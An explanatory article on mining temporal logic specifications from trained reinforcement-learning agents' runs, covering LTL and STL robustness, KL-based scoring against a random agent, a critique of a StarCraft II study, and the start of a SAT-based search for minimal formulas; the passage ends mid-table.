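# Learning temporal logic descriptions of what a trained agent does

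## What does it mean to describe an agent in temporal logic?

A temporal logic description of a trained agent is a short formula about the order of events in the agent's behaviour. For example, a formula can express that a robot always collects a parcel before it goes to the office, or that it never drives over a wet floor. Most of these agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that picks an action in each situation. The policy is usually a neural network, and an engineer can learn almost nothing about what the robot will do from reading the network's numerical weights. Specification mining instead takes records of the agent's runs and searches for formulas that hold for those runs and fail for some other behaviour, such as that of an agent acting at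 random.

### From runs to traces

A run of the agent produces a *trajectory*, the raw record of states, observations and actions in order. For a delivery robot, this may consist of camera images, coordinates and wheel speeds, recorded many times a second. Somebody first has to choose a list of *propositions*, which are yes-or-no statements about a single step. A program then records which of them are true at each step of the trajectory, and the resulting sequence is a *trace*. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *labelling function* for the function that assigns to each state the set of propositions true in it. The chosen list is the *vocabulary*, and it limits what a formula can describe. Without a proposition for a low battery, no formula can express that the robot takes short cuts when its battery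 runs low.

Suppose a robot carries parcels in an office building, and we describe its runs with three propositions: p (the robot picks up the parcel), o (it is at the office) and w (it is on wet floor). *Learning Temporal Properties for Explainability and Verification* (Roy, 2024) uses a similar example, in which a robot has to collect waste from an office, then empty it into a container, and keep off a wet area. Two runs of the trained parcel robot give the traces [∅, p, ∅, o] and [p, ∅, o, ∅], where ∅ marks a step at which no proposition is true. Two runs of another robot, perhaps an untrained one, give [o, ∅, p, ∅] and [∅, p, w, o]. These last two are the *comparison traces*, which a formula about the trained robot should reject.

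### Next, eventually, always, until

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, takes the connectives of ordinary logic (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then") and adds operators for time. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) credits the logic to Pnueli, in 1977, and the version for finite traces to De Giacomo and Vardi, in 2013. The finite version suits agents, whose runs normally come to an end. It has four operators that matter here, with φ and ψ standing for any formulas:

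- X φ, "next": φ is true at the next step.
- F φ, "eventually": φ is true now or at some later step.
- G φ, "always": φ is true now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first step. The trace [∅, p, ∅, o] satisfies X p, F o and G¬w. It also satisfies ¬o U p, which means the robot stays away from the office until it picks up the parcel. The trace [o, ∅, p, ∅] violates ¬o U p, because the robot is at the office two steps before the pickup.

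Nesting the operators expresses order. The formula F p ∧ F o means that the robot picks up the parcel at some point and is at the office at some point, in either order, and all four traces satisfy it. The stricter formula F(p ∧ F o) means that the robot picks up the parcel at some step and is at the office at that step or later.

The last step of a finite trace has no next step, so X needs a convention there. *LeanLTL* (2025) distinguishes a strong next, which is always false at the last step, from a weak next, which is always true there. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) uses the strong next, and X means strong next from here on. Other formulas also change meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, G F o means that the robot is at the office infinitely often, but on a finite trace it means only that the robot is at the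 office at the last step. The trace [p, ∅, o, ∅] therefore violates G F o, even though the robot has made its delivery.

The formula F(p ∧ F o) ∧ G¬w means that the robot picks up the parcel, later reaches the office, and is never on wet floor. It combines the order of events with a prohibition, and a person can check it by hand in a minute.

| Trace | Robot | F(p ∧ F o) | G¬w | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
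| [∅, p, ∅, o] | trained | true | true | true |
| [p, ∅, o, ∅] | trained | true | true | true |
| [o, ∅, p, ∅] | comparison | false: no office after the pickup | true | false |
| [∅, p, w, o] | comparison | true | false: wet floor at the third step | false |

A *separating formula* is true of all the agent's traces and false of all the comparison traces. The first half of this formula rules out the robot that visits the office too early, and the second half rules out the robot that drives through water.

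### Signals and robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL) can express quantities that yes-or-no propositions leave out. Its basic statements compare a real-valued signal with a threshold, and its temporal operators apply over a time window. For example, if d is the robot's distance in metres from the nearest wet patch, the formula G[0,4](d ≥ 0.5) means that the robot stays at least half a metre from any wet patch at every step from 0 to 4.

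Besides a verdict of true or false, STL gives each signal a *robustness*, a number for how comfortably the signal satisfies the formula or how badly it violates it. *Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements* (2025), which applies the logic to electricity grids, sets out the usual rules. A statement d ≥ c scores d − c at each step. "Not" reverses the sign and "and" takes the smaller of two scores. G takes the minimum over its window and F the maximum. Suppose the robot's distances at the five steps are 2.0, 1.4, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.8. Subtracting the threshold of 0.5 gives 1.5, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.3, and so

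robustness = min(1.5, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 1.3) = 0.4.

The robot satisfies the formula with 40 centimetres to spare. If the threshold were 1 metre, the same signal would score −0.1, a violation by 10 centimetres at step 2. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states the general theorem that a signal satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. A score of exactly zero does not determine whether the signal satisfies the formula. Because G takes a minimum, the score depends only on the worst step, so a robot that spent all five steps at 0.9 metres would score the same 0.4 as one that came that close only once.

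### The learning problem

Checking a formula against a trace is mechanical, but finding a good formula is hard. In their survey of the field, *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, Neider and Roy (2025) state the standard task. The input is two disjoint finite sets of traces, the positive ones (here the agent's) and the negative ones (here the comparison traces), and the output is a separating formula of minimal size. Many practical methods produce a small formula that may not be minimal, using search techniques that range from logic solvers to neural networks. *Formula size* is the number of operators and literals, where a literal is a proposition or its negation. For example, F(p ∧ F o) ∧ G¬w has five operators and three literals, so its size is 8.

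Without the demand for smallness the task is trivial, as Neider and Roy point out. For any agent trace and any comparison trace, one can write down the first step at which they differ, using a row of X operators to reach it, and then stitch these differences together. In the example, the trained robot's first trace differs from [o, ∅, p, ∅] at the first step, where ¬o holds, and from [∅, p, w, o] at the third, where ¬w holds. Its second trace differs from both comparison traces at the first step, where p holds. The patchwork is

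(¬o ∧ X X ¬w) ∨ p,

and it separates the four traces perfectly. It is also worthless as an account of the robot, being a list of accidents of the sample. On hundreds of traces such a list would grow with the number of pairs, whereas F(p ∧ F o) ∧ G¬w would stay at size 8.

A small formula can also miss important behavior, at least with so few traces. The formula ¬o ∧ G¬w has size 4 and also separates the two sets. It means that the robot does not start at the office and never touches wet floor, but it doesn't mention the parcel. A search for the shortest separating formula would stop at size 4 and never reach the formula about delivery. More comparison traces help. For example, adding [∅, ∅, ∅, o], from a robot that goes to the office with no parcel, would rule out the shorter formula, because this trace satisfies ¬o ∧ G¬w but violates F(p ∧ F o) ∧ G¬w. The content of a mined formula therefore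 depends heavily on which traces the agent's are compared with. Neider and Roy observe that with no comparison traces, the smallest formula that fits is "true", which holds of every trace. Methods that learn from the agent's traces alone therefore need a criterion other than small size, for example that the formula be so specific that no other fitting formula of the permitted size implies it.

### From software to learned policies

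The task comes from software engineering. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of automatically generating properties of code to Wegbreit and Caplain in the 1970s. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) introduced the name "specification mining". Verification tools can check a program against formal rules, but programmers were reluctant to write the rules. Ammons and colleagues therefore recorded how running programs called a library of functions and summarised the frequent patterns as a state machine, a diagram of permitted sequences.

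Their opening example is a server program that opens a network socket, prepares it, accepts connections and closes it at the end. One rarely taken branch quits without closing the socket. Since most recorded runs would miss that branch, a miner could learn the correct rule from the faulty program, and a verification tool could then use the rule to find the fault. The method assumes that common behaviour is mostly correct, which is reasonable for a program that has already passed some tests. Later tools produced formulas instead of state machines. Bathie and colleagues identify Texada (2015) as the first to handle every LTL formula on finite traces.

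Researchers applied these methods to learned policies because such policies are opaque even to the people who trained them. *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues, 2022) gives that reason and cites user studies in which people preferred explanations of a whole policy to explanations of single actions. It uses temporal logic because the formulas, unlike a reward function or a network, translate into short sentences, carry over to other environments and combine into larger strategies. Whether people read the formulas correctly is a separate empirical question. Applying the methods to learned policies also undermines the old assumption that regular behavior reflects the intended rules. Nobody wrote the policy to follow a protocol, so the regularities a miner finds are evidence of what training produced, whether or not anyone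 wanted it.

### Description, prediction and aim

Readers can interpret the formula F(p ∧ F o) ∧ G¬w, under the heading "what the robot does", in several ways. The narrowest interpretation is that it describes only the recorded runs, so checking the traces is enough to determine whether it is true.

Sequeira and colleagues want formulas that predict what an agent will do in runs nobody has recorded yet, such as that it will eventually take a certain action given current conditions. A perfect fit to recorded traces is weak evidence for such a prediction. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with FrozenLake, a small grid game in which a player must reach a goal without falling into holes. From two winning and two losing traces, the miner correctly extracted the formula that the player eventually reaches the goal, along with a rule that the player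 never moves up. That rule distinguished the wins from the losses, but a controller built to obey both formulas steered the player straight down into a hole. Adding that loss to the sample produced a rule against two of the three holes, and the next controller steered the player into the third. The miner found "avoid all the holes" only after another round. Because the traces were wins and losses, the miner was inferring the rules of the game rather than the habits of a trained agent, but the problem with small samples is the same for both.

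In Roy and Huang's method, a teacher labels traces as acceptable or not, and a final test on new traces bounds the chance of accepting a bad formula. Given a tolerated error rate ε and a small probability δ, the probability that the method accepts a formula that misjudges more than a fraction ε of traces is below δ. An accepted formula may still not be equivalent to the true one. The bound also covers only traces drawn from the same distribution as the test traces, so it no longer applies if the robot moves to another building and the distribution changes.

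The most ambitious reading takes the formula as a statement of what the agent is after. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, adopt it openly: they treat the traces as attempts at an unknown task and look for the formula that best explains them. Let a be the share of traces that satisfy a candidate formula, and r the probability that uniformly random actions would satisfy it. Assuming that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance (a ≥ r), they rank candidates by

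a ln(a/r) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − r)),

which is large when the agent does reliably what chance would rarely bring about. Suppose the parcel robot always delivers and always stays dry, while random driving delivers in 1 run out of 100 and stays dry in 90. Delivery then scores ln 100, about 4.6, and staying dry scores ln(1/0.9), about 0.1. Delivery is much the better candidate for the task, which agrees with common sense.

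But the calculation assumes that the vocabulary can express what the agent is trying to do. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal; if p stands for picking up any package, both flights produce the same trace. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), a goal orients behaviour towards what is likely to achieve it, so it also affects what the agent would do in situations that have not arisen. The trained robot may keep off wet floor because training penalised it for skidding, or because its shortest route happens to be dry. Both explanations fit G¬w, and the only way to tell them apart is to flood the shortest route and watch what the robot does. A file of old traces meets none of the conditions that *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists for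 identifying a goal from behaviour even in principle: full observability, an agent that maximises its utility optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and the freedom to design those environments and test the agent in them.

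## How does one get from an agent's runs to formulas, and what did this show in StarCraft II?

Sequeira and colleagues at SRI International, a research institute, derived readable formulas from recorded runs of a trained agent. They built a combat scenario in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players command armies of several unit types. They also wrote an expert agent by hand, so they could check whether the method recovered its rules.

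### The game and the three agents

The agent commands a small infantry force at the bottom of the map and has to destroy the enemy command centre at the top. Three lanes lead upwards, and impassable terrain blocks each of them with probability one half. In half of the games, two siege tanks defend the command centre. Two lesser buildings, each with guards, stand halfway up the map. If the agent kills a building's guards, the building disappears and in most cases reinforcements take its place. The most valuable of these buildings is the Starport, which yields aircraft called Banshees. Banshees fly over the terrain and no enemy unit can shoot at them, so an agent that captures the Starport has a guaranteed route to victory. A game ends when the command centre falls, when the agent has no units left, or after 250 steps.

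The expert goes down a list of six rules and acts on the first that applies:

1. If the centre lane is open and the command centre has no defenders, attack the command centre.
2. If there are Banshees, attack the command centre with the Banshees alone.
3. If there is a Starport and its guards are weaker than the agent's force, attack the Starport.
4. If there is a clear path to the command centre and its defenders are weaker, attack the command centre.
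5. If one of the lesser buildings has weaker guards, attack that building.
6. Otherwise do nothing.

The trained agent is a neural network that learned by reinforcement learning. It received a large reward for destroying the command centre, smaller rewards for kills, and penalties for lost units and elapsed time. Sequeira and colleagues trained several versions and kept the best, which still played much worse than the expert. The comparison traces came from a random agent, which picks its actions uniformly.

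Each agent played 1,000 games from the same 1,000 random starting positions. The expert destroyed the command centre in 52% of them, the trained agent in 13% and the random agent in 4%. The trained agent ran out of time in 64% of its games, but it lost its whole army in only 24%, compared with 63% for the random agent. Sequeira and colleagues consider a mediocre agent a harder test than a good one, because poor play is often less coherent and so harder to describe.

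### Choosing the vocabulary

The game engine provides the type, position and health of every unit. At each step, a program computes 51 hand-built features from these data. Twenty-five describe the situation, such as whether the command centre has defenders or whether the agent has aircraft. The other 26 describe what the agent is doing, such as advancing on the Starport. A feature with several values, such as the relative cost of the two armies, becomes one proposition for each value.

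Even features that sound simple depend on chosen thresholds. A group of units counts as "advancing" on a target if its direction of movement is within 1.15 radians (about 66 degrees) of the straight line to it, so units moving mostly sideways can count. Sequeira and colleagues set such thresholds by trying values until the features seemed to describe the game accurately.

They also chose the features with the expert's rules in view, looking for the smallest set that would describe the strategies meaningfully. The rules mention Banshees, defenders and obstructed lanes, and the vocabulary has propositions for all of these. This makes the rules easier to find, so a match is weaker evidence for the method than it would be if somebody who didn't know the rules had picked the features. The vocabulary does not capture the rules perfectly, however. Rules 3 to 5 compare the strength of two forces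 by a formula that accounts for how well each unit type fights each other type, whereas the vocabulary contains only the forces' relative cost in game resources. For the trained agent, whose rules nobody knew, features picked to suit the expert may leave out whatever the network responds to.

### Sorting the runs into clusters

An agent may use one strategy when the centre lane is open and another when it isn't. A formula true of every run would have to be vague enough to cover both. Sequeira and colleagues therefore sorted the runs into clusters before looking for formulas. Clustering requires a measure of how different two runs are. Since runs vary in length, they first converted each one into a fixed-length list of numbers.

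For a proposition about the situation, the number is a discounted count. Each step at which the proposition is true adds 0.99^t, where t is the time of the step. A step at the start adds 1 and a step at time 100 adds 0.37, so the count distinguishes a run in which the Banshees arrive early from one in which they arrive late. Order matters more for actions, so each number is for an ordered pair, such as "advance, then attack". The program finds every pair of steps l < m where the agent advances at step l and attacks at step m, and averages e^−(m−l) over these pairs. If the agent advances at step 1 and attacks at steps 2 and 4, the result is (e^−1 + e^−3)/2, or about 0.21. The number for "attack, then advance" in the same run is zero. For the trained agent, this procedure gave 5,365 numbers per run.

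The clustering algorithm starts with each run in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two nearest clusters. It measures the distance between two clusters by their two least similar members, which keeps clusters compact. It does not determine when to stop merging, so Sequeira and colleagues tried every number of clusters from two to ten and kept the one with the best ratio of spread between clusters to spread within them, which was four for both agents. They clustered 900 runs per agent and set aside another 100 for evaluation, but they report no satisfaction rates for those 100. The expert's runs formed clusters of 245, 224, 224 and 207, while the trained agent's runs were more scattered and formed clusters of 535, 158, 2 and 205.

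Sequeira and colleagues used replays to interpret the clusters. In the trained agent's cluster of 535 runs, the units usually go for one of the lesser buildings and then wander around the middle of the map, apparently avoiding the enemy. In the cluster of 158, they capture the Starport and send the Banshees against the command centre. In the cluster of 205, they all die while attacking a lesser building. Sequeira and colleagues draw no conclusion from the cluster of two, which is too small to characterise.

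### Templates with some slack

Ordinary temporal operators are too strict for an agent that acts partly at random. If the agent attacks at 95% of the steps, the formula G attack ("always attack") is false, just as it would be if the agent never attacked. Sequeira and colleagues therefore defined soft versions of "always" and "until". The soft formula G[0,d; r] φ is true if φ holds in at least a fraction r of the steps from 0 to d. With d = 4 and r = 0.8, four steps out of five are enough.

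They then restricted the search to formulas of two shapes, or templates:

- *condition-action*: F(condition ∧ X G[0,d; r] action)
- *action-goal*: F((action ∧ ¬goal) U[1,1000; r] goal)

The condition-action template means that at some step the condition is true and the agent then performs the action for at least a fraction r of the next d + 1 steps. The action-goal template means that, starting at some step, the agent performs the action for at least a fraction r of the time until the goal is reached. The limit of 1,000 steps has no effect because no game lasts longer than 250 steps.

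The search fills the blanks in every possible way. Conditions and goals come from the features about the situation and their negations, and actions come from the features about what the agent is doing. There are 15 permitted values of d, from 0 to 200, and four of r, from 0.7 to 1. Even counting each feature as a single proposition, this gives 50 × 26 × 15 × 4 = 78,000 condition-action formulas and 5,200 action-goal formulas. A computer can check them all against a few thousand traces. But pairs of condition-action formulas alone would number about three billion, and Sequeira and colleagues found a direct search for combined strategies infeasible. They instead searched for good single formulas, which they call tactics, and then built strategies from tactics that share a proposition, as when "Banshees are present" is the goal of one tactic and the condition of another.

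Both templates begin with F, which makes them weaker than they look. "Whenever the enemy has no Hellions, the agent attacks" would need a G at the front. The condition-action template requires only that this happen at least once in the game. With d = 0, it requires only a single step of the action, whatever the value of r.

### Scoring a formula against a random agent

Thousands of these formulas are true of most runs, many of them only because of how the game works. For example, the enemy has a command centre at the start of every game, whoever is playing. To separate what the agent does from what would happen anyway, Sequeira and colleagues used the score from Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, which ranked delivery above staying dry as the parcel robot's task.

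The derivation computes how probable the recorded runs would be if the demonstrator were trying to satisfy a formula φ. As before, a is the rate at which the demonstrator's runs satisfy φ. The rate under uniformly random actions is now b, since r stands for the fraction in the soft operators. Knowing a does not determine which satisfying traces the demonstrator will produce, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy to choose, among the distributions that fit a, the one that assumes nothing further. In that distribution, the satisfying traces keep the same proportions to one another that they have under random actions, and so do the violating traces. Only the total probabilities change, from b to a for the satisfying traces and from 1 − b to 1 − a for the violating ones. Each satisfying trace is therefore a/b times as probable as under random actions, and each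 violating trace (1 − a)/(1 − b) times as probable.

Now suppose that k of n independent runs satisfy φ. Multiplying the factors and taking logarithms gives

k ln(a/b) + (n − k) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)),

which measures how much better "trying to satisfy φ" explains the runs than random action does. Nobody knows a, so one estimates it by the observed share k/n. Dividing by n then gives the familiar score:

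score = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b, respectively. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. The expression has the same value for φ and ¬φ, so it cannot distinguish an agent that pursues something from one that avoids it. Requiring the demonstrator to do at least as well as chance, a ≥ b, removes this ambiguity.

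Suppose that 90% of the agent's runs and 20% of the random agent's satisfy a formula. The score is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.354 − 0.208 ≈ 1.15 nats.

For a formula true of 99% of the agent's runs and 95% of the random agent's, it is

0.99 ln(0.99/0.95) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.05) = 0.041 − 0.016 ≈ 0.025 nats.

The second formula describes the agent more reliably, but nearly any agent would satisfy it. At the first formula's 1.15 nats per run, ten runs are about 95,000 times as probable if the agent is trying to satisfy the formula as they are if it acts at random. At the second formula's 0.025 nats per run, they are only about 1.3 times as probable.

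If no random run satisfies the formula, b is zero and the score is infinite. Sequeira and colleagues avoid this by replacing zero with a very small number, which caps the score at 23.03, the largest in their tables. A formula gets this score when all the agent's runs satisfy it and none of the 1,000 random ones do. If the random agent's true rate of satisfying the formula were 1 in 2,000, which a sample of 1,000 could easily miss, the score would be only 7.6.

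### What the search found for the expert

For each cluster, Sequeira and colleagues list the three highest-scoring situation features, and the best action leading up to each and the best action following it. Some of the condition-action tactics are below. Each rate is the share of runs that satisfy the formula.

| Agent and cluster | Condition, then action | Agent | Random agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
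| Expert, 224 runs (open path) | command centre has no defenders, then ground units target it for 60 steps | 0.78 | 0.01 | 3.13 |
| Expert, 207 runs (Banshees) | Banshees present, then they target the command centre for 60 steps | 1.00 | 0.00 | 23.03 |
| Expert, 224 runs (cautious) | command centre has defenders, then ground units stay idle for 200 steps | 0.34 | 0.00 | 7.27 |
| Expert, 245 runs (obstructed path) | own army has the cost advantage, then ground units target the command centre for 50 steps | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
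| Trained, 158 runs | Banshees present, then they attack for 100 steps, at least 90% of the time | 0.39 | 0.00 | 8.22 |
| Trained, 535 runs | close to a lesser building, then the army attacks for 200 steps, at least 70% of the time | 0.69 | 0.09 | 1.07 |
| Trained, 535 runs | enemy has no Hellions, then ground units target the command centre for one step | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

Sequeira and colleagues report a good match with the expert's rules, and the evidence is strong for some of them. The tactic about an undefended command centre corresponds to rule 1, the tactic about Banshees to rule 2, and long idleness in front of a defended command centre to rule 6. A reader who saw only these three lines of the table could make a fair guess at half of the expert's program.

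The match with the other rules is looser. Sequeira and colleagues claim that the method recovered the role of relative strength, which matters in rules 3 to 5, but the condition-action tactics behind that claim are true of 2% or 3% of a cluster of 245 runs, which is five to seven games. Rule 3, the attack on the Starport, shows up only indirectly, through the presence of the Banshees it yields. Sequeira and colleagues also interpret one tactic in the Banshee cluster as ground units holding back while the aircraft attack. But the tactic is an action-goal formula with "Banshees present" as the goal, so it places the idleness before the aircraft arrive, and a single idle step just before then would make it true.

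### What the search found for the trained agent

The clearest result comes from the 158 runs with Banshees. In the mined tactics, the army attacks until aircraft are present, and the aircraft then attack until the command centre is gone. The agent destroyed the command centre in 70% of these runs, or about 110 games. It won 13% of its games overall, which would be roughly 117 out of 900, so nearly all of its victories belong to this cluster, and the formulas describe how it won them. They also show that the expert orders its Banshees to target the command centre, while the trained agent gives the broader order to move to a place and fight whatever is on the way.

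For the 535 runs that make up most of the agent's behaviour, the formulas are much less informative. The highest-scoring situation feature reaches only 0.23 nats, compared with 3.06 in the Banshee cluster. One tactic describes an advance on a lesser building followed by a long attack. Sequeira and colleagues interpret two more as a later phase in which the agent attacks the command centre after killing the Hellions or the Marauders, which guard the lesser buildings. The Hellion formula supports this reading only weakly, because it is true if the ground units target the command centre for a single step while there are no Hellions, and a third of the starting positions have no Hellions.

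In the replays, the units wander about the middle of the map. Sequeira and colleagues found no high-scoring tactic that corresponds to this, so they attribute the wandering to indecision rather than to anything the agent had learned. This inference holds only if the templates and the 51 features could have expressed a learned reason for wandering. A policy of keeping out of range of the nearest enemy, for instance, would be hard to write with them.

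The table has almost certainly swapped the labels of the two remaining clusters. The rows labelled as the cluster of two runs include satisfaction rates of 0.96, 0.93 and 0.85, but two runs can only produce rates of 0, 0.5 and 1. The rows labelled as the cluster of 205 contain only rates of 1.00 and 0.50. Sequeira and colleagues read the formulas labelled as those of the 205 lost games as a tactic of destroying a lesser building and then approaching the defended command centre. That tactic scores 10.82, one of the highest values in the table, but it appears to be based on a single game.

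With the labels exchanged, the most distinctive feature of the 205 lost games is that the agent has no units left, which is true of practically all of these runs and 63% of the random agent's. The best action-goal tactic for this feature is that the ground units attack at least 70% of the time until the whole army is gone. This describes the games accurately, but the destruction of the agent's own army fills the template's "goal" slot.

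The odd result comes from the choice of comparison traces. Sequeira and colleagues compare each cluster with *all* of the random agent's runs, so any feature that sorted runs into the cluster will also score well. Over all games, the trained agent loses its army far less often than the random agent (24% against 63%), so the condition a ≥ b would have rejected the formula. But within a cluster of lost games, losing the army is typical. Starting positions have the same effect. One of the top features of the expert's cautious cluster is the absence of a Starport, which holds in 72% of the cluster's runs and 54% of the random agent's. Since the game generator leaves the Starport out of half of all positions, this feature mostly reflects which games ended up in the cluster. One remedy, which the data would allow, is to compare each cluster only with the random agent's runs from the same starting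 positions.

A random agent is also a limited baseline, because faults that the trained agent shares with it cannot score highly. For example, one possible order makes units walk to a place while ignoring any enemies they meet. The trained agent uses this order 68% of the time and the random agent 69%, while the expert never uses it. This habit is one of the most striking differences between the trained agent and the expert, and may well help to explain why the trained agent loses, but it is unremarkable when compared with the random agent. Sequeira and colleagues raise a related difficulty for future work, in which they would like to study the decisive moments of a game separately. A random agent may never reach those moments, which would leave nothing to compare the trained agent with.

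### Older templates

Templates came to this field from software engineering. In the late 1990s, Matthew Dwyer and colleagues catalogued the patterns that engineers' formal requirements tend to follow. One is "absence", G¬x, and another is "response", G(x → F y), which means every x is eventually followed by a y. The mining tool Texada accepts any template. According to Kasenberg and Scheutz's *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017), the user enters a formula with blanks, and Texada returns every way of filling them that meets the user's thresholds for how often the pattern must occur in the recorded traces and how reliably it must hold.

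Sequeira and colleagues consider their soft operators closely related to Texada's reliability threshold, but they stress that Texada has no comparison traces and so cannot distinguish what an agent does on purpose from features that happen to go together. In their experience, that distinction was the core of the problem. A software log contains comparatively little besides the program's own actions, whereas a game contains terrain, enemies and rules that would produce regularities under any player. Comparison with the random agent filters out many of these regularities, but the lost games show that a pattern can occur more often than chance without being intended.

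Templates also limit what a search can find. A group at Singapore Management University that included Pateria, Subagdja and Tan worked without templates on another StarCraft task. They stored the action sequences of a trained team in a neural memory model that generalises them into strategies. The output is not a formula that someone can check against a new trace.

### What a competent demonstrator adds

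The score was meant for competent demonstrators. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested their method on a robot in a grid of coloured tiles. The robot already had the rule to reach a charging tile and avoid lava. A human gave five demonstrations to teach it a further rule, that it must not recharge while wet. From 930 candidate formulas, the method selected the rule that if the robot is charging after being in water, it must have visited a drying tile in between.

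The search computed b for only 172 formulas, about 18% of the candidates, and took 95 seconds. It could skip a formula if a stronger one, which implied it, was true of the same demonstrations. Fewer random runs satisfy the stronger formula, so it has a lower b and therefore a higher score. Five demonstrations were enough because there were few candidates and every demonstration was a genuine attempt at the task.

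The record of what happened can mislead when an agent's attempts fail. Kasenberg and Scheutz show this with a world of two states, good and bad. The action "try" leads to the good state with probability 0.01, and "don't try" never does. Their demonstrator's goal was to always be in the good state, written G good. It tried at every step of three ten-step runs and succeeded once. They scored each candidate formula by its *violation cost*, the smallest number of steps that must be deleted from a run to make the formula true, with later steps counting for less, and compared this with the cost for a random policy. A search that used only the states visited found G good in 2 of 20 attempts and in the others selected a formula that can never be true. A search that also used the actions and the probabilities of their outcomes found G good in all 20.

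The satisfaction rates in the StarCraft results measure outcomes, so an agent that attacks the command centre in every game and is always beaten back gets the same rate for "command centre destroyed" as one that never attacks. Tactics about actions only partly make up for this. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method handles this better, but it needs the exact probability of every transition, and its running time grows steeply. A search with the action-based score took about nine hours on a vacuum-cleaning task with 77 states, and StarCraft II is far too large for the method.

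A stronger assumption about the demonstrator's competence can replace the comparison traces. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, point out that nobody wants to show a robot how to spill a drink to supply a negative example. They assume instead that the demonstrator keeps some quantity, such as path length, within a known margin of the minimum the task allows. Any path that improves on the demonstration by more than this margin must break the rules of the task, since otherwise the demonstration would fall outside the margin. Suppose a parcel robot travels 20 metres and its path is at most 10% longer than necessary. Every path shorter than 20/1.1, or about 18.2 metres, must then violate the true formula. If the direct way to the office is 12 metres long and misses the parcel, "eventually reach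 the office" can't be the whole task.

The algorithm proposes the smallest formula that fits the demonstrations, then searches for a path that satisfies it too efficiently compared with the demonstrations. If it finds one, it uses that path as a negative example and proposes another formula. Chou and colleagues applied this to simulated robot arms and quadrotors. They note that if the shortest path through two places happens to visit them in the required order, the demonstration contains no evidence that the order was required.

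A trained agent's competence is often in doubt. The trained StarCraft agent won 13% of its games and spent many of the rest wandering. If an analyst assumed that it played nearly optimally, the search would treat each detour as deliberate and produce spurious rules to explain it. The condition a ≥ b is a much weaker assumption, but for some of what the agent was trained to do, even this fails or holds only because of how the runs were sorted.

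Later versions of the demonstration approach make the assumption more flexible. The maximum-entropy derivation above treats the demonstrator as if it chose complete traces, including the outcomes of chance events in the environment. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) replaces this with a model from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. In this model, the demonstrator reacts to events as they happen and cannot foresee them. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) treats the demonstrator's competence as a number. The analyst can set it by hand, which helps when there are few demonstrations, or estimate it from the share of runs that satisfy the candidate formula, which works when there are many. The estimate is easy to make with 1,000 recorded games, but a low value could mean either that the agent pursues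 the candidate task badly or that it is pursuing something else.

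## How does an exact search find the shortest formula?

The StarCraft II search could find only formulas that fit its two templates, whereas an exact search considers every formula that the vocabulary and operators allow. It returns one of the smallest formulas that separate the agent's traces from the comparison traces. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) turns this search into a series of problems for a SAT solver. The solver takes a statement in ordinary logic, without temporal operators, and either finds values for its true-or-false variables that make the statement true or proves that no such values exist.

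### Turning the search into a puzzle

The method fixes a number n and uses the solver to check whether any formula with n nodes separates the traces. The nodes are the parts of the formula, arranged as a graph. For example, X(¬w U o) means that from the second step on, the parcel robot keeps off wet floor until it reaches the office. Its graph has five nodes: w, ¬w, o, ¬w U o and the whole formula. Each node has a higher number than the nodes it is built from, so the graph has no loops, and node n is always the whole formula.

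The solver has to fill in an unknown graph. It does this with three groups of variables:

- x(i, a) is true if node i carries the label a, which is a proposition or an operator.
- left(i, j) and right(i, j) are true if node j is the left or right child of node i.
- y(i, t), of which every trace has its own set, is true if the part of the formula at node i holds at step t.

Some constraints make sure that the graph is a formula. Every node has exactly one label, node 1 is a proposition, and every later node has one left and one right child with lower numbers. (The solver ignores children that a label doesn't need.)

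Other constraints make y(i, t) match the label of node i. If node i carries the label w, then y(i, t) is true at exactly the steps where the trace contains w. If it carries ¬ and its child is node j, then y(i, t) is the opposite of y(j, t). For X, y(i, t) equals y(j, t + 1), except at the last step, where y(i, t) is false. For U with children j and k, y(i, t) is true if y(k, s) is true at some step s from t onwards and y(j, ·) is true at every step from t up to s − 1. Neider and Gavran wrote these rules for infinite traces that end in a repeating loop, but the rules also work for finite traces with small changes.

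The last constraints require y(n, 1) to be true for each of the agent's traces and false for each comparison trace. One solution for n = 5 is below. Each group of four digits gives a node's truth values at the four steps of a trace, with 1 for true.

| Node | Label | Children | Agent [∅, p, ∅, o] | Agent [p, ∅, o, ∅] | Comparison [o, ∅, p, ∅] | Comparison [∅, p, w, o] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
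| 1 | w | none | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 | 0010 |
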